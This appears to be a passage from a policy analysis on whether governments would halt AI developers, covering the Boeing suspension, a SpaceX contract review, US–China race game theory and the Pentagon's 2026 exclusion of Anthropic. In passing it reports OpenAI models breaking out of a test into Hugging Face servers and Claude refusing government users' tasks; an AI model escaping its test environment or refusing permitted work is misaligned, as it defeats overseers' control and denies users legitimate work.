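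The government then made exceptions to its ban on Boeing. In August 2003 the Pentagon extended a Boeing contract by $56.7 million to keep the company's Delta II rockets launching GPS satellites, according to the aerospace reporter Furniss. On 30 September the Air Force bought a Boeing launch for a spy satellite under what U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific's *Air Force Awards Final EELV Buy II* (2003) calls a "compelling need exception". The satellite had to launch from the West Coast, where Lockheed had no launch pad, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003). Satellite Today's *Boeing Wins $54 Million USAF Launch Contract* (2004) reports that the Air Force cited national security in August 2004 when it lifted the ban again for four more GPS launches, worth $54 million.

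Peter Teets, then undersecretary of the Air Force, announced Boeing's suspension and also defended the exception for spy satellites. Both decisions concerned the same company and the same offence. The Air Force gave Lockheed the work that Lockheed could do and went back to Boeing for the rest. This is unusually direct evidence that reliance leads officials to narrow a sanction.

The case gives much less support to the claim that governments will refuse to halt a supplier they need. The Air Force expected Boeing's suspension to last two or three months but kept it in place for 20, the longest for any major defence contractor, according to Jablonski in *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*. It also began to reduce its reliance on Boeing by allowing Lockheed to develop a West Coast launch site. It said it would help with the $220 million pad, though this would not be ready for the spy satellite's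 launch in 2005.

In his testimony to Congress, *Non-Responsibility in DHS Contractors*, the law professor Charles Tiefer (2007) used this case to argue that the government can be tough with even its largest contractors if it keeps a few waivers in reserve. He counted two waivers, together worth about $100 million, against roughly $1 billion of work that Boeing lost. He seems to have omitted the GPS extension of August 2003, but including it would not change the comparison much.

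Reliance probably helped to end Boeing's suspension in March 2005. Boeing had reimbursed the Air Force $1.9 million and agreed to outside monitoring, which gave officials a legitimate reason to lift the suspension. But Teets also called it "imperative that we have two proven launch systems" (quoted in FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*), and the Air Force then resumed planning for its next launch competition. The public record doesn't show which reason mattered more.

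The suspension was also far milder than a halt. It covered new government contracts, and Boeing launched a military communications satellite five weeks after the suspension began. The Air Force never had to give up a service it was already using and could not replace.

### The SpaceX review of 2025

During his quarrel with Musk in early June 2025, President Trump suggested cutting the government's ties with Musk's businesses. On 9 June an official at the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies for "scorecards" on their SpaceX contracts. The scorecards had to list each contract's value and whether a viable competitor existed, according to Investing.com's *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025).

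The White House's review of SpaceX contracts was officially meant to find waste, according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital* (2025). Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam* put the contracts at about $22 billion and cited Reuters' sources as saying that the White House was preparing for possible retaliation against Musk. In July, Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reported that officials had concluded the Defense Department and NASA could not do without most of the contracts.

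Here a President had publicly raised the idea of dropping a supplier, and officials reviewed the contracts and found that the government needed the company too much to do so. That fits the argument better than anything in the Boeing case. But cancelling the contracts would have averted no great danger, so officials had little reason to accept the loss of the supplier. Their conclusion shows that reliance can protect a company from a President's anger, which is easier than protecting it when its product might cause a catastrophe. The quarrel had also started to ease by the time Fox Business wrote about the review in June, and that alone might have saved some contracts.

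At the same time, Pentagon officials were considering a smaller role for SpaceX in Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system. The system had not been built, so nobody yet depended on SpaceX's part in it. Similarly, nobody yet depends on a future model, which is another reason to expect less resistance to halting training than to withdrawing a model in use.

### The "too big to debar" dispute

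Lawyers have argued for years about bribery by indispensable suppliers. In 2011 Drury Stevenson and Nicholas Wagoner suggested that the largest US contractors had become too big to debar, or ban from government contracts. According to *New Podcast*, from POGO, a group that monitors government spending, enforcement agencies had never imposed a company-wide ban on a contractor for breaking the US law against bribing foreign officials. The OECD later counted two debarments in 427 foreign bribery cases between 1999 and 2014, a figure discussed in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the “Too Big to Debar” Problem a Problem?* (2015).

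Tillipman, who later wrote about the Pentagon's AI contracts, replied in *A House of Cards Falls* (2012) that the phrase was mostly a slogan. US procurement rules allow debarment to protect the government from a contractor it cannot trust, but not to punish past misconduct. If a company has repaired its controls and dismissed the people who paid the bribes, officials may have no proper grounds to debar it, whatever its size. On this view, a low number of debarments doesn't show that any company has escaped the law.

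Tillipman is right that the count proves little. It doesn't separate companies that governments needed from those they could easily have replaced, and officials may have spared many of them only because a ban would have ruined innocent employees. But Tillipman also defends leniency by arguing that large contractors allow the government to provide critical functions, which treats reliance as a good reason not to exclude a supplier. The law allows such leniency, since officials do not have to exclude a contractor even when they have grounds to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*.

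The two sides therefore disagree less about how officials behave than about whether they are right to behave that way. Stevenson and Wagoner wanted the government to find more suppliers so that companies would take the threat of debarment seriously. The Global Anticorruption Blog preferred larger fines, which can hurt a company just as much but let the government keep its supplier. Fines are a sensible way to deter bribery but a poor substitute for halting a dangerous model, which would still be running after the developer had paid.

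## The argument that halting would hand the lead to China

A government may refuse to halt its developers even if it depends on none of them. Its armed forces might use no AI at all, but its leaders might believe that a hostile neighbour is building models that will one day win wars. Leaders of a country with no rival that has an AI industry might also reject a halt, because their army can hardly find a target without a commercial model. Different things would change the minds of these two groups of leaders.

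The army that depends on AI could accept a halt if it got an exemption or enough time to switch to another developer's model. It could also accept a long training halt, because nobody would be overtaking it. An exemption or a choice of suppliers would not reassure the leaders who fear their neighbour. They object most to a training halt, but they might accept one if the neighbour also stopped and let them verify that it had.

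The United States relies on frontier AI companies and also competes with China for the lead, so it is hard to tell why it would refuse a halt. Reliance is the more likely reason for officials to refuse to halt deployment, while concern about China is the more likely reason to refuse to halt training. The two reasons overlap in the search for software flaws, where an agency relies on staying ahead.

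### The premises

The race argument holds that a country must not halt its own developers because a rival, usually China, would then gain the lead. It needs three premises:

1. A halt would cost the United States its lead in AI.
2. China would not stop its own developers.
3. Falling behind China would be worse than the danger that the halt would avert.

People have mostly used the argument against measures much milder than a halt. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, recounts that supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws told Congress the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The same year, OpenAI warned officials that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. If the argument is persuasive against a reporting rule, it should be far more persuasive against an order to stop training.

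The claim that China would not stop can mean that it would keep going if the United States halted alone, or that it would keep going even if the United States offered to halt in return. The first is enough to argue against a unilateral halt, but someone who thinks a deal is not worth seeking has to show that China would refuse one or cheat on it.

### Two games from the same facts

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the value of the lead. Suppose that an AI disaster would cost each country 100 points. The chance of a disaster is 10 per cent if both countries keep training, 6 per cent if only one does, and zero if both halt. A country that trains alone gains the lead, and the other loses as many points as the leader gains.

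Suppose first that the lead is worth 8 points. A country that continues alone gets 8 points for the lead minus 6 for the risk of disaster, or +2. The country that halted loses 8 points for the lead and 6 for the risk, which totals −14. In each cell the American result comes first.

| Lead worth 8 points | China halts | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 0, 0 | −14, +2 |
| **US continues** | +2, −14 | −10, −10 |

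This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both halted. If China halts, the United States gets +2 by continuing and 0 by halting. If China continues, the United States gets −10 by continuing and −14 by halting. China reasons the same way, so both continue and end up at −10.

Now suppose that the lead is worth only 5 points, with the same chances of disaster.

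| Lead worth 5 points | China halts | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 0, 0 | −11, −1 |
| **US continues** | −1, −11 | −10, −10 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to halt if the other halts and to continue if the other continues. Neither government is tempted to cheat, because training alone would lower its payoff by a point. But each still fears being the only one to halt. With these numbers, the United States should halt if it thinks China is more likely than not to halt.

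With these chances of disaster, a lead worth more than 6 points produces a prisoner's dilemma, and one worth between 4 and 6 points produces an assurance game. Below 4 points, a country should halt even if its rival continues. The technology and the other side's intentions are the same in both tables. josefely (2026) argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work. Both tables support this, since the country that halts alone always gets the worst result.

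Officials who see the race with China as a prisoner's dilemma have to think that the leader could use its advantage for something very valuable while probably keeping its models under control. Those who see it as an assurance game have to think that a lead won by dangerous training isn't worth much, perhaps because the winner would lose control of its models too.

Officials can move from one belief to the other without trusting their rival any more than before. Suppose an accident persuades both governments that the chances of disaster are one and a half times what they had thought, so 15 per cent if both train and 9 per cent if only one does. A lead is still worth 8 points, but training alone now yields 8 − 9, or −1, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

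### How much of a lead a halt would cost

Estimates of the American lead range from a few months to about two years, partly because they measure different things. The federal leaders cited by Axios thought the country was six to twelve months ahead in using AI for defence. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, puts the lead in AI research at a few months.

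Chinese writers see even that lead shrinking. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an article on AI and world order, points to Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July. It ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. Zhou chose results that favor Chinese companies, and a model can win one test but be weaker on others. Still, these results would be hard to reconcile with a lead of several years in finished models.

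The American advantage over China is far larger in computing power than in existing models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77 per cent of total AI computing capacity and China 12 per cent, a ratio of more than six to one. Parrack puts the ratio at about nine to one in October 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a ratio of ten to one and converts it into a lead of one or two years. Officials who speak of a six-month lead are comparing existing models, while the longer estimates concern what each country could build and run.

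Parrack argues that the United States can "pace" AI without falling behind China, which means running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to sell and use models. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American company could give up much of that advantage and still keep up. OpenAI has also lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might slow research less than it seems to.

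Parrack's two figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, so we can estimate how much a cap would slow a company down. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a 15 per cent limit on the share of computing power that a company spends on making models more capable. The company in their example starts at 64 per cent. If its Chinese counterpart stayed at 64 per cent, the American company's research computing would fall from 3.5 times the Chinese company's to about 0.8 times, and its research would be about a tenth slower. At that rate a six-month lead would last around five years. The real figure could be very different, but even a severe cap doesn't obviously hand China the lead.

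A training halt, by contrast, cuts research computing for new models to zero. If the United States were six months ahead and halted for a year while China continued at its usual speed, it would end the year six months behind. If it then worked 1.9 times as fast as China, it would gain 0.9 months on China every month and draw level after nearly seven months. But Parrack's 1.9 applies when the two countries have equally good models. If China were ahead, it could use its better models to speed up its own research, so catching up might take much longer or never happen. On these numbers, the United States would probably still be ahead after a three-month halt, but lose the lead if it halted alone with no end date.

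A country with far more computing power than its rival would still have more AI at work if it halted training. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, and each puts half a unit into research. Parrack calculates that the United States would have 8.5 units left to run models, 17 times China's 0.5. A full training halt would free up the other half unit too. The extra computing power matters for jobs such as defending thousands of computer networks at once. It helps less if a better model can do things that no number of copies of a weaker model can.

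Parrack considers how the advantage might fail. China could pool its computing power in one project while American companies stayed divided, but each leading American company could match a Chinese effort that used half of China's computing power while giving up little. The United States could also fall behind by accident, which is a real danger when nobody can measure a rival's progress precisely. To guard against this, it could set its research spending at twice China's and put only the remainder into safety and security. But that would be pacing, and a government that had ordered a complete halt would not have this protection.

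The objection that export controls might fail looks more serious. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecast that Chinese chipmakers would still lag in 2027 and 2028 and that China would still depend partly on smuggled chips. On that forecast, US controls matter a great deal for a few years. But in the months before the Beijing summit of May 2026, the Trump administration eased its controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, describes a US government still undecided whether to bargain with its controls or enforce them strictly. If the government lets China buy the chips, the ninefold advantage will shrink whether or not it halts any AI company.

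An American halt would also slow China somewhat. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, or steal the models and research secrets. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that there would be less to copy if American companies stopped improving their models. Parrack adds that without better security the lead is partly illusory, since a thief could erase much of it overnight. How much of China's progress depends on American work is unknown, so nobody can say how much of the lead lost in a halt this effect would offset.

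### What Chinese officials have said and agreed to

China would almost certainly not stop if the United States halted alone. When the heads of American AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed Anthropic's Dario Amodei's call as "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). Amodei had also warned about the dangers of Chinese dominance, so the ministry was replying to someone who wanted China kept behind. Singer, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the reply reflected the rivalry and that China's response may change if Chinese companies find catastrophic risks in their own models.

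Writers in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, have taken those risks seriously without concluding that anyone should stop. In July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Zhong Yan (2026) published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on who should take the blame if AI escapes control. It called loss of control a real risk but said that refusing to develop or use AI was never the right response.

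The journal went further in November. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical problems of governing AI worldwide, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that AI could develop goals humans did not intend, and even threaten human survival, during an "intelligence explosion" of very rapid improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal's website published the passage again eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so its inclusion was unlikely to be an editorial mistake.

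This is evidence that influential people in Beijing worry about the danger that a mutual halt would address, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to one. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion, and Qing Yuan doesn't call for slowing down. The essay blames unnamed countries' export controls for a loss of trust that has blocked cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Qing Yuan wants to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which would leave training halts until last.

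The two countries have also agreed on little. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but little cooperation on AI had followed by May 2026, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed that month to hold government talks on AI. Before the two leaders' Washington summit in September, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected a working group or a hotline at best. One of them, Kevin Allison, thought the two sides meant different things by risk, since Beijing cares most about protecting the Party.

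Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the accounts of that meeting barely match. Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), the Chinese government's account had one line on AI, which covered better communication, preventing security risks and keeping the technology "always under human control", but not Bessent's point about military action. Bessent's account and the Chinese one both included human control, but nobody claimed an agreement to slow or stop training.

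Chinese regulators and companies have also begun to treat loss of control as a problem at home, and Beijing's AI safety framework of September 2026 lists it as a risk. Emily Otto, who contributed to the discussion before the September summit, sees this as common ground, since either government would try desperately to stop a system that was improving itself out of control. The Chinese Communist Party cares so much about political control that it has its own reasons to fear such a system. Chinese leaders may be moving towards the assurance game shown in the tables, but they have not said what they would do if the United States offered to halt. The Trump administration refused a slowdown of its own in September, so it has not tested how they would respond.

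### Whether falling behind is worse than the danger

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, gives the fullest reply to the claim that speed makes a country safer. Abiri calls the policy behind this claim the "Regulation Sacrifice". It rests on the view that each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri rejects the three assumptions the policy depends on: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer overall.

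According to Abiri, the gap between American and Chinese models on performance tests fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, a government that gives up safety rules to extend it accepts a permanent loss for a temporary benefit. But the rapid spread of AI advances also helps China overtake a country that has halted development. And a small gap in test scores can hide a large one in what the models can do, because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test.

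Abiri argues that good regulation reduces uncertainty, attracts investment and sometimes pushes companies to invent, as environmental standards did for electric cars. This is a reasonable defence of testing and disclosure, the kind of oversight Abiri was writing about. The argument doesn't apply to a training halt, which is meant to stop development.

Abiri's reply is most convincing on whether racing makes a country safer. In the near term, the main threats are cyberattacks and disinformation on a huge scale. Biological weapons come next, since capable models could help modestly equipped groups build them, followed later by systems that nobody can control. An American lead offers little protection against terrorists using a capable American model, and none against a model that has escaped its American developer. If these are the main dangers, falling behind China may be much less harmful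 than the race argument assumes.

The race argument also depends on what a lead would win. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities count, how large the gap must be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter in a war. Bauschard adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it is not obvious that the American government would still control it.

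A very large lead might even be dangerous to hold. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) warns that rivals who expect the United States to become overwhelmingly powerful may attack before it does, whether or not their fear is justified. A US promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival would be hard to believe, because a government with that much power could break it with few consequences, and a later President might want to. In the tables, the risk of such a war reduces the value of the lead and makes an assurance game more likely.

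American officials presumably do not think every month of the lead is vital, since they let Nvidia sell better chips to China. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) similarly argues that Washington cannot claim to want to win the race while protecting loopholes for China. Officials may have thought they got something worth more in return, or that keeping China dependent on American chips would preserve the lead for longer. Still, a government that will trade part of its lead for commercial concessions can hardly maintain that no reduction in danger would justify giving up as much of it.

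### The best case for continuing

Defenders of the race argument can accept much of this and still oppose a unilateral halt. They might first argue that an American halt would leave most of the shared risk in place if Chinese developers kept training. In the tables, a halt cuts the chance of disaster only from 10 to 6 per cent, and the developers who create the remaining risk answer to Beijing. The United States would also give up its influence over how the most capable models behave and who gets to use them.

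Defenders can also point out that nobody knows in advance which capability will matter. In early December 2026, the National Security Agency and two other US government bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in breaking codes and finding security flaws. Commenting on the statement in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects AI to gain abilities that nobody was considering, some of which would have terrifying consequences if American companies did not have a large lead. A country that discovers a security weakness first can repair its own systems before anyone exploits it, so even a temporary lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

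A secure lead might also make an agreement on safety easier to reach. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and kept its advantage in computing power, and Anthropic thinks engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed in this scenario. In the other, China catches up through loopholes and distillation. Anthropic would profit from controls on its Chinese competitors, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its motives. A country with a comfortable lead can slow down and offer concessions with less risk of quickly falling behind than a country that is level with its rival.

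A mutual halt that nobody can verify could be worse for the United States than no deal. If the lead is worth 8 points, China gains 2 points by training in secret while the United States keeps its word, so American officials should expect it to cheat. The United States would then end up at −14, compared with −10 under open competition, and might not discover the cheating until China revealed a better model. American companies would also struggle to hide a large training run from their own staff, some of whom would go to the press, while the Chinese government could probably keep one secret for longer.

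In the mid-2010s the United States and China agreed to stop hacking each other, but Elly Rostoum, an analyst who discussed the September summit, considers that deal pretty much gone. A hacked company may notice the intrusion, whereas a secret training run harms nobody at first, so there may be no victim to report it.

Even so, the fear of cheating doesn't by itself rule out an agreement. If a kept agreement is worth 0 points and a broken one −14, signing is better than a race worth −10 as long as the chance of cheating is below about 70 per cent. Even imperfect inspection could bring it below that. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. But Singer calls the science of verification nascent and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Until someone shows that inspectors could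 detect a hidden training run in China, the fear of cheating is the strongest reason for an American official to reject a long mutual halt, and it would apply even if the armed forces used no AI.

### Trade threats as a way to a mutual deal

If China prefers racing to any deal it is likely to get, the United States could make racing less attractive. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept an agreement on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to throttle China with trade restrictions, and should use that threat to obtain a deal that binds both countries.

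The tables above treat a mutual halt as a draw, but a halt that froze today's positions would leave the United States ahead. If accepting second place for good were worth −12 to China, it would rather race, at −10, than sign. If the United States could impose trade restrictions that lowered China's payoff from racing by 3 points, to −13, China would do better by signing. The United States could also offer terms that let China catch up. Signing would then be less bad for China and a smaller threat would be enough, but the United States would give up some of the lead that the race argument is meant to protect.

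Trade penalties could also help keep an agreement in force. When the lead is worth 8 points, a country gains 2 by cheating, so a penalty of 3 removes the temptation if it is sure to be imposed. The United States would be tempted too, so China must also be able to impose a penalty. It could do so by restricting exports of rare earths and critical minerals, which American manufacturers need. According to DigiChina, China had suspended its export controls on these only until November 2026.

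China would probably doubt the threat after a year in which Washington eased its chip controls. But because sales have resumed, Washington could stop them again, which would hurt Chinese companies that have built their plans around Nvidia's chips. The threat could also backfire. Chinese officials already describe export controls as an attempt to contain their country, and Qing Yuan blames such controls for the lack of trust. Beijing might respond to new restrictions by spending more on domestic chips, which would weaken future threats.

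The proposal also assumes a President who wants American developers to slow down. Trade restrictions can change how much Beijing would lose by halting, but they don't help an American agency that would lose a model it uses every day. If China accepted, American officials could no longer cite Chinese competition as a reason to let their own companies keep training.

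## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a test of reliance

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 had little to do with China, so it is a useful test of the effect of reliance alone. In late February, one day before the United States went to war with Iran, the Defense Department decided to drop Anthropic, which supplied the only frontier model on its classified networks. If reliance stops officials from acting against a supplier, it should have stopped them then.

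### Anthropic's two conditions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Throughout that time, the terms of use for the Pentagon forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without human control. The department at first saw no security problem in these restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. By January 2026 the terms allowed many uses that a cautious company might have refused, including offensive cyber operations.

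The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the Pentagon asked for the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Pentagon officials claim that Anthropic presented 25 pages of restrictions, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a *New York Times* article republished by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. By February, only the two conditions were left.

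Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department or a contractor had installed it. So although Anthropic does not give the department Claude's weights, it could not have switched Claude off during an operation and could only have stopped supplying new versions.

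Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Hegseth at the Pentagon on 24 February. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the conditions. The court later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

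Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology immediately, adding "We don't need it, we don't want it", but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to stop. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the formal designation, dated 3 March, covered only defence work. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

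Between those two dates, Emil Michael was still trying to make a deal. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The department apparently would have kept Claude if it could have used the model on its own terms.

### Who sets the terms of military use

The department held that the military decides how to fight, within the law, and that a vendor has no place in the chain of command. Hegseth compared Anthropic with Raytheon, which doesn't tell the armed forces how to use its missiles.

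Officials also had practical objections. One told Axios that the two conditions left a considerable gray area, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses or have Claude unexpectedly block one. According to Michael, Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the department call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception. A commander under attack can hardly wait for that call. The D.C. Circuit also noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

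Michael thought relying on one producer was a mistake, whatever its terms. He told reporters in September that if the department had relied only on Gemini and Google had fallen behind, soldiers would have been stuck with an inferior model (Vincent).

Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions. In a reply quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei said its conditions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Anthropic's testing had convinced it that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also believed that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. The Pentagon can already collect information such as social media posts and concealed carry permits, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, explains that AI makes this more worrying because a shortage of skilled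 linguists and analysts has forced agencies to concentrate on important targets, while a model can process everything at once.

The Raytheon comparison is weaker than it looks because Raytheon can test a missile until it knows fairly precisely what the missile will do, while an AI developer knows that its model may fail in ways nobody has yet seen. A developer that refuses to sell such a model for autonomous weapons is giving a safety warning as much as claiming a veto. The department has a better case on surveillance, because Congress should decide how closely the state may watch its citizens, but Congress had not done so for AI.

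The two sides may not have been far apart in practice, and were mainly arguing about who had the right to decide. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in either of the disputed ways, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he shared Anthropic's red lines, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026).

The courts have split over whether the department could go beyond refusing to buy from Anthropic. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and struck them down on 27 August, finding that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic. Her case concerned a law about sabotage by an "adversary". The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, which covers sabotage by "any person", and the company challenged that designation in Washington. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it,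 because suspension would have forced the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither court doubted that the department may choose another supplier, but Lin would not let it punish a supplier for public criticism. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

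### How long the replacement took

The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Engineers had to remove each connection to Claude separately, and any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. One person told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office takes the Pentagon months. Users also had to learn the faults of a new model, because every model fails differently.

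In June Michael said that the department had completed about two-thirds of the move (MeriTalk). The department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems that month, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In August officials told *The New York Times* that close to 100 per cent of the military systems that once used Claude had switched. But on 10 September Michael put the figure at about 90 per cent and expected to finish by the end of the month. The two figures may measure different things, or the officials who spoke in August may have been too optimistic.

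The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Guatemala's Prensa Libre ran the BBC's Spanish-language version as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The department had planned to stop by the end of August but ran late because Claude was in so many systems, according to iNews24's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean article based on the BBC's reporting.

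The BBC's report came 220 days after the President's order, so the whole department took about seven months to switch. The last third of the work took roughly as long as the first two-thirds.

Maven's switch took less time, even though Maven was the most important system that used Claude. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". If he meant July at the latest, the switch took at most about five months, counting the month or more before it began.

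Users who needed Claude less gave it up much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it almost immediately, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. On 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel said that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

Seven months is probably longer than the department would need in an emergency. The President had given it six, so it did not have to finish sooner, and some of the work took place during a war. But the department also had advantages that it might not have next time. OpenAI, Google and xAI already had Pentagon contracts. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move, and did not want to deprive troops of important tools during major combat. An agency whose supplier went offline immediately would have to manage without the model until engineers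 installed another.

### Signs that reliance restrained the government

The six-month phase-out is the clearest sign that reliance affected the decision. Agencies that could easily do without Claude lost it within days. The Pentagon kept using it in Iran after the ban, and a senior official had conceded in February that replacing it would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. The agencies all received the same order on the same day, and the main difference between them was how much they needed the model, so the difference in timing is good evidence that reliance can delay an exclusion.

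On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The designation barred the Pentagon from using it. "Panic set in", a former official told *The New York Times*. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was nevertheless allowed to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. It used them to test the military's own networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

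Senior NSA officials argued that finding and repairing flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos. A senior official who had recently left the government said that shutting down its use would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". The phrase combines reliance with the race argument, since it implies that a rival would keep its weapons.

Officials who want to keep a tool may exaggerate what they would lose without it. But the officials in this case kept the tool even though the department had declared its maker a national-security risk. Judge Lin also noted that the government had offered no evidence explaining why it would work with such a company on Mythos. It is unclear whether this exception outlasted the department's final break with Anthropic in October.

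The NSA's exception also shows how quickly reliance can return. In February no agency depended on Mythos, because Anthropic had not released it. By August officials were describing its loss as a kind of disarmament. The department could replace Claude as it existed in early 2026, but it could not ensure that another company would match Anthropic's next model.

The Air Force's reversal is weaker evidence. In mid-July, the Air Force told many of the biggest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing all their business with the Pentagon. Within a month, it told them to "stand by" and that they did not have to remove anything for the time being. *The New York Times* concluded that Hegseth was struggling to punish Anthropic without handicapping the military.

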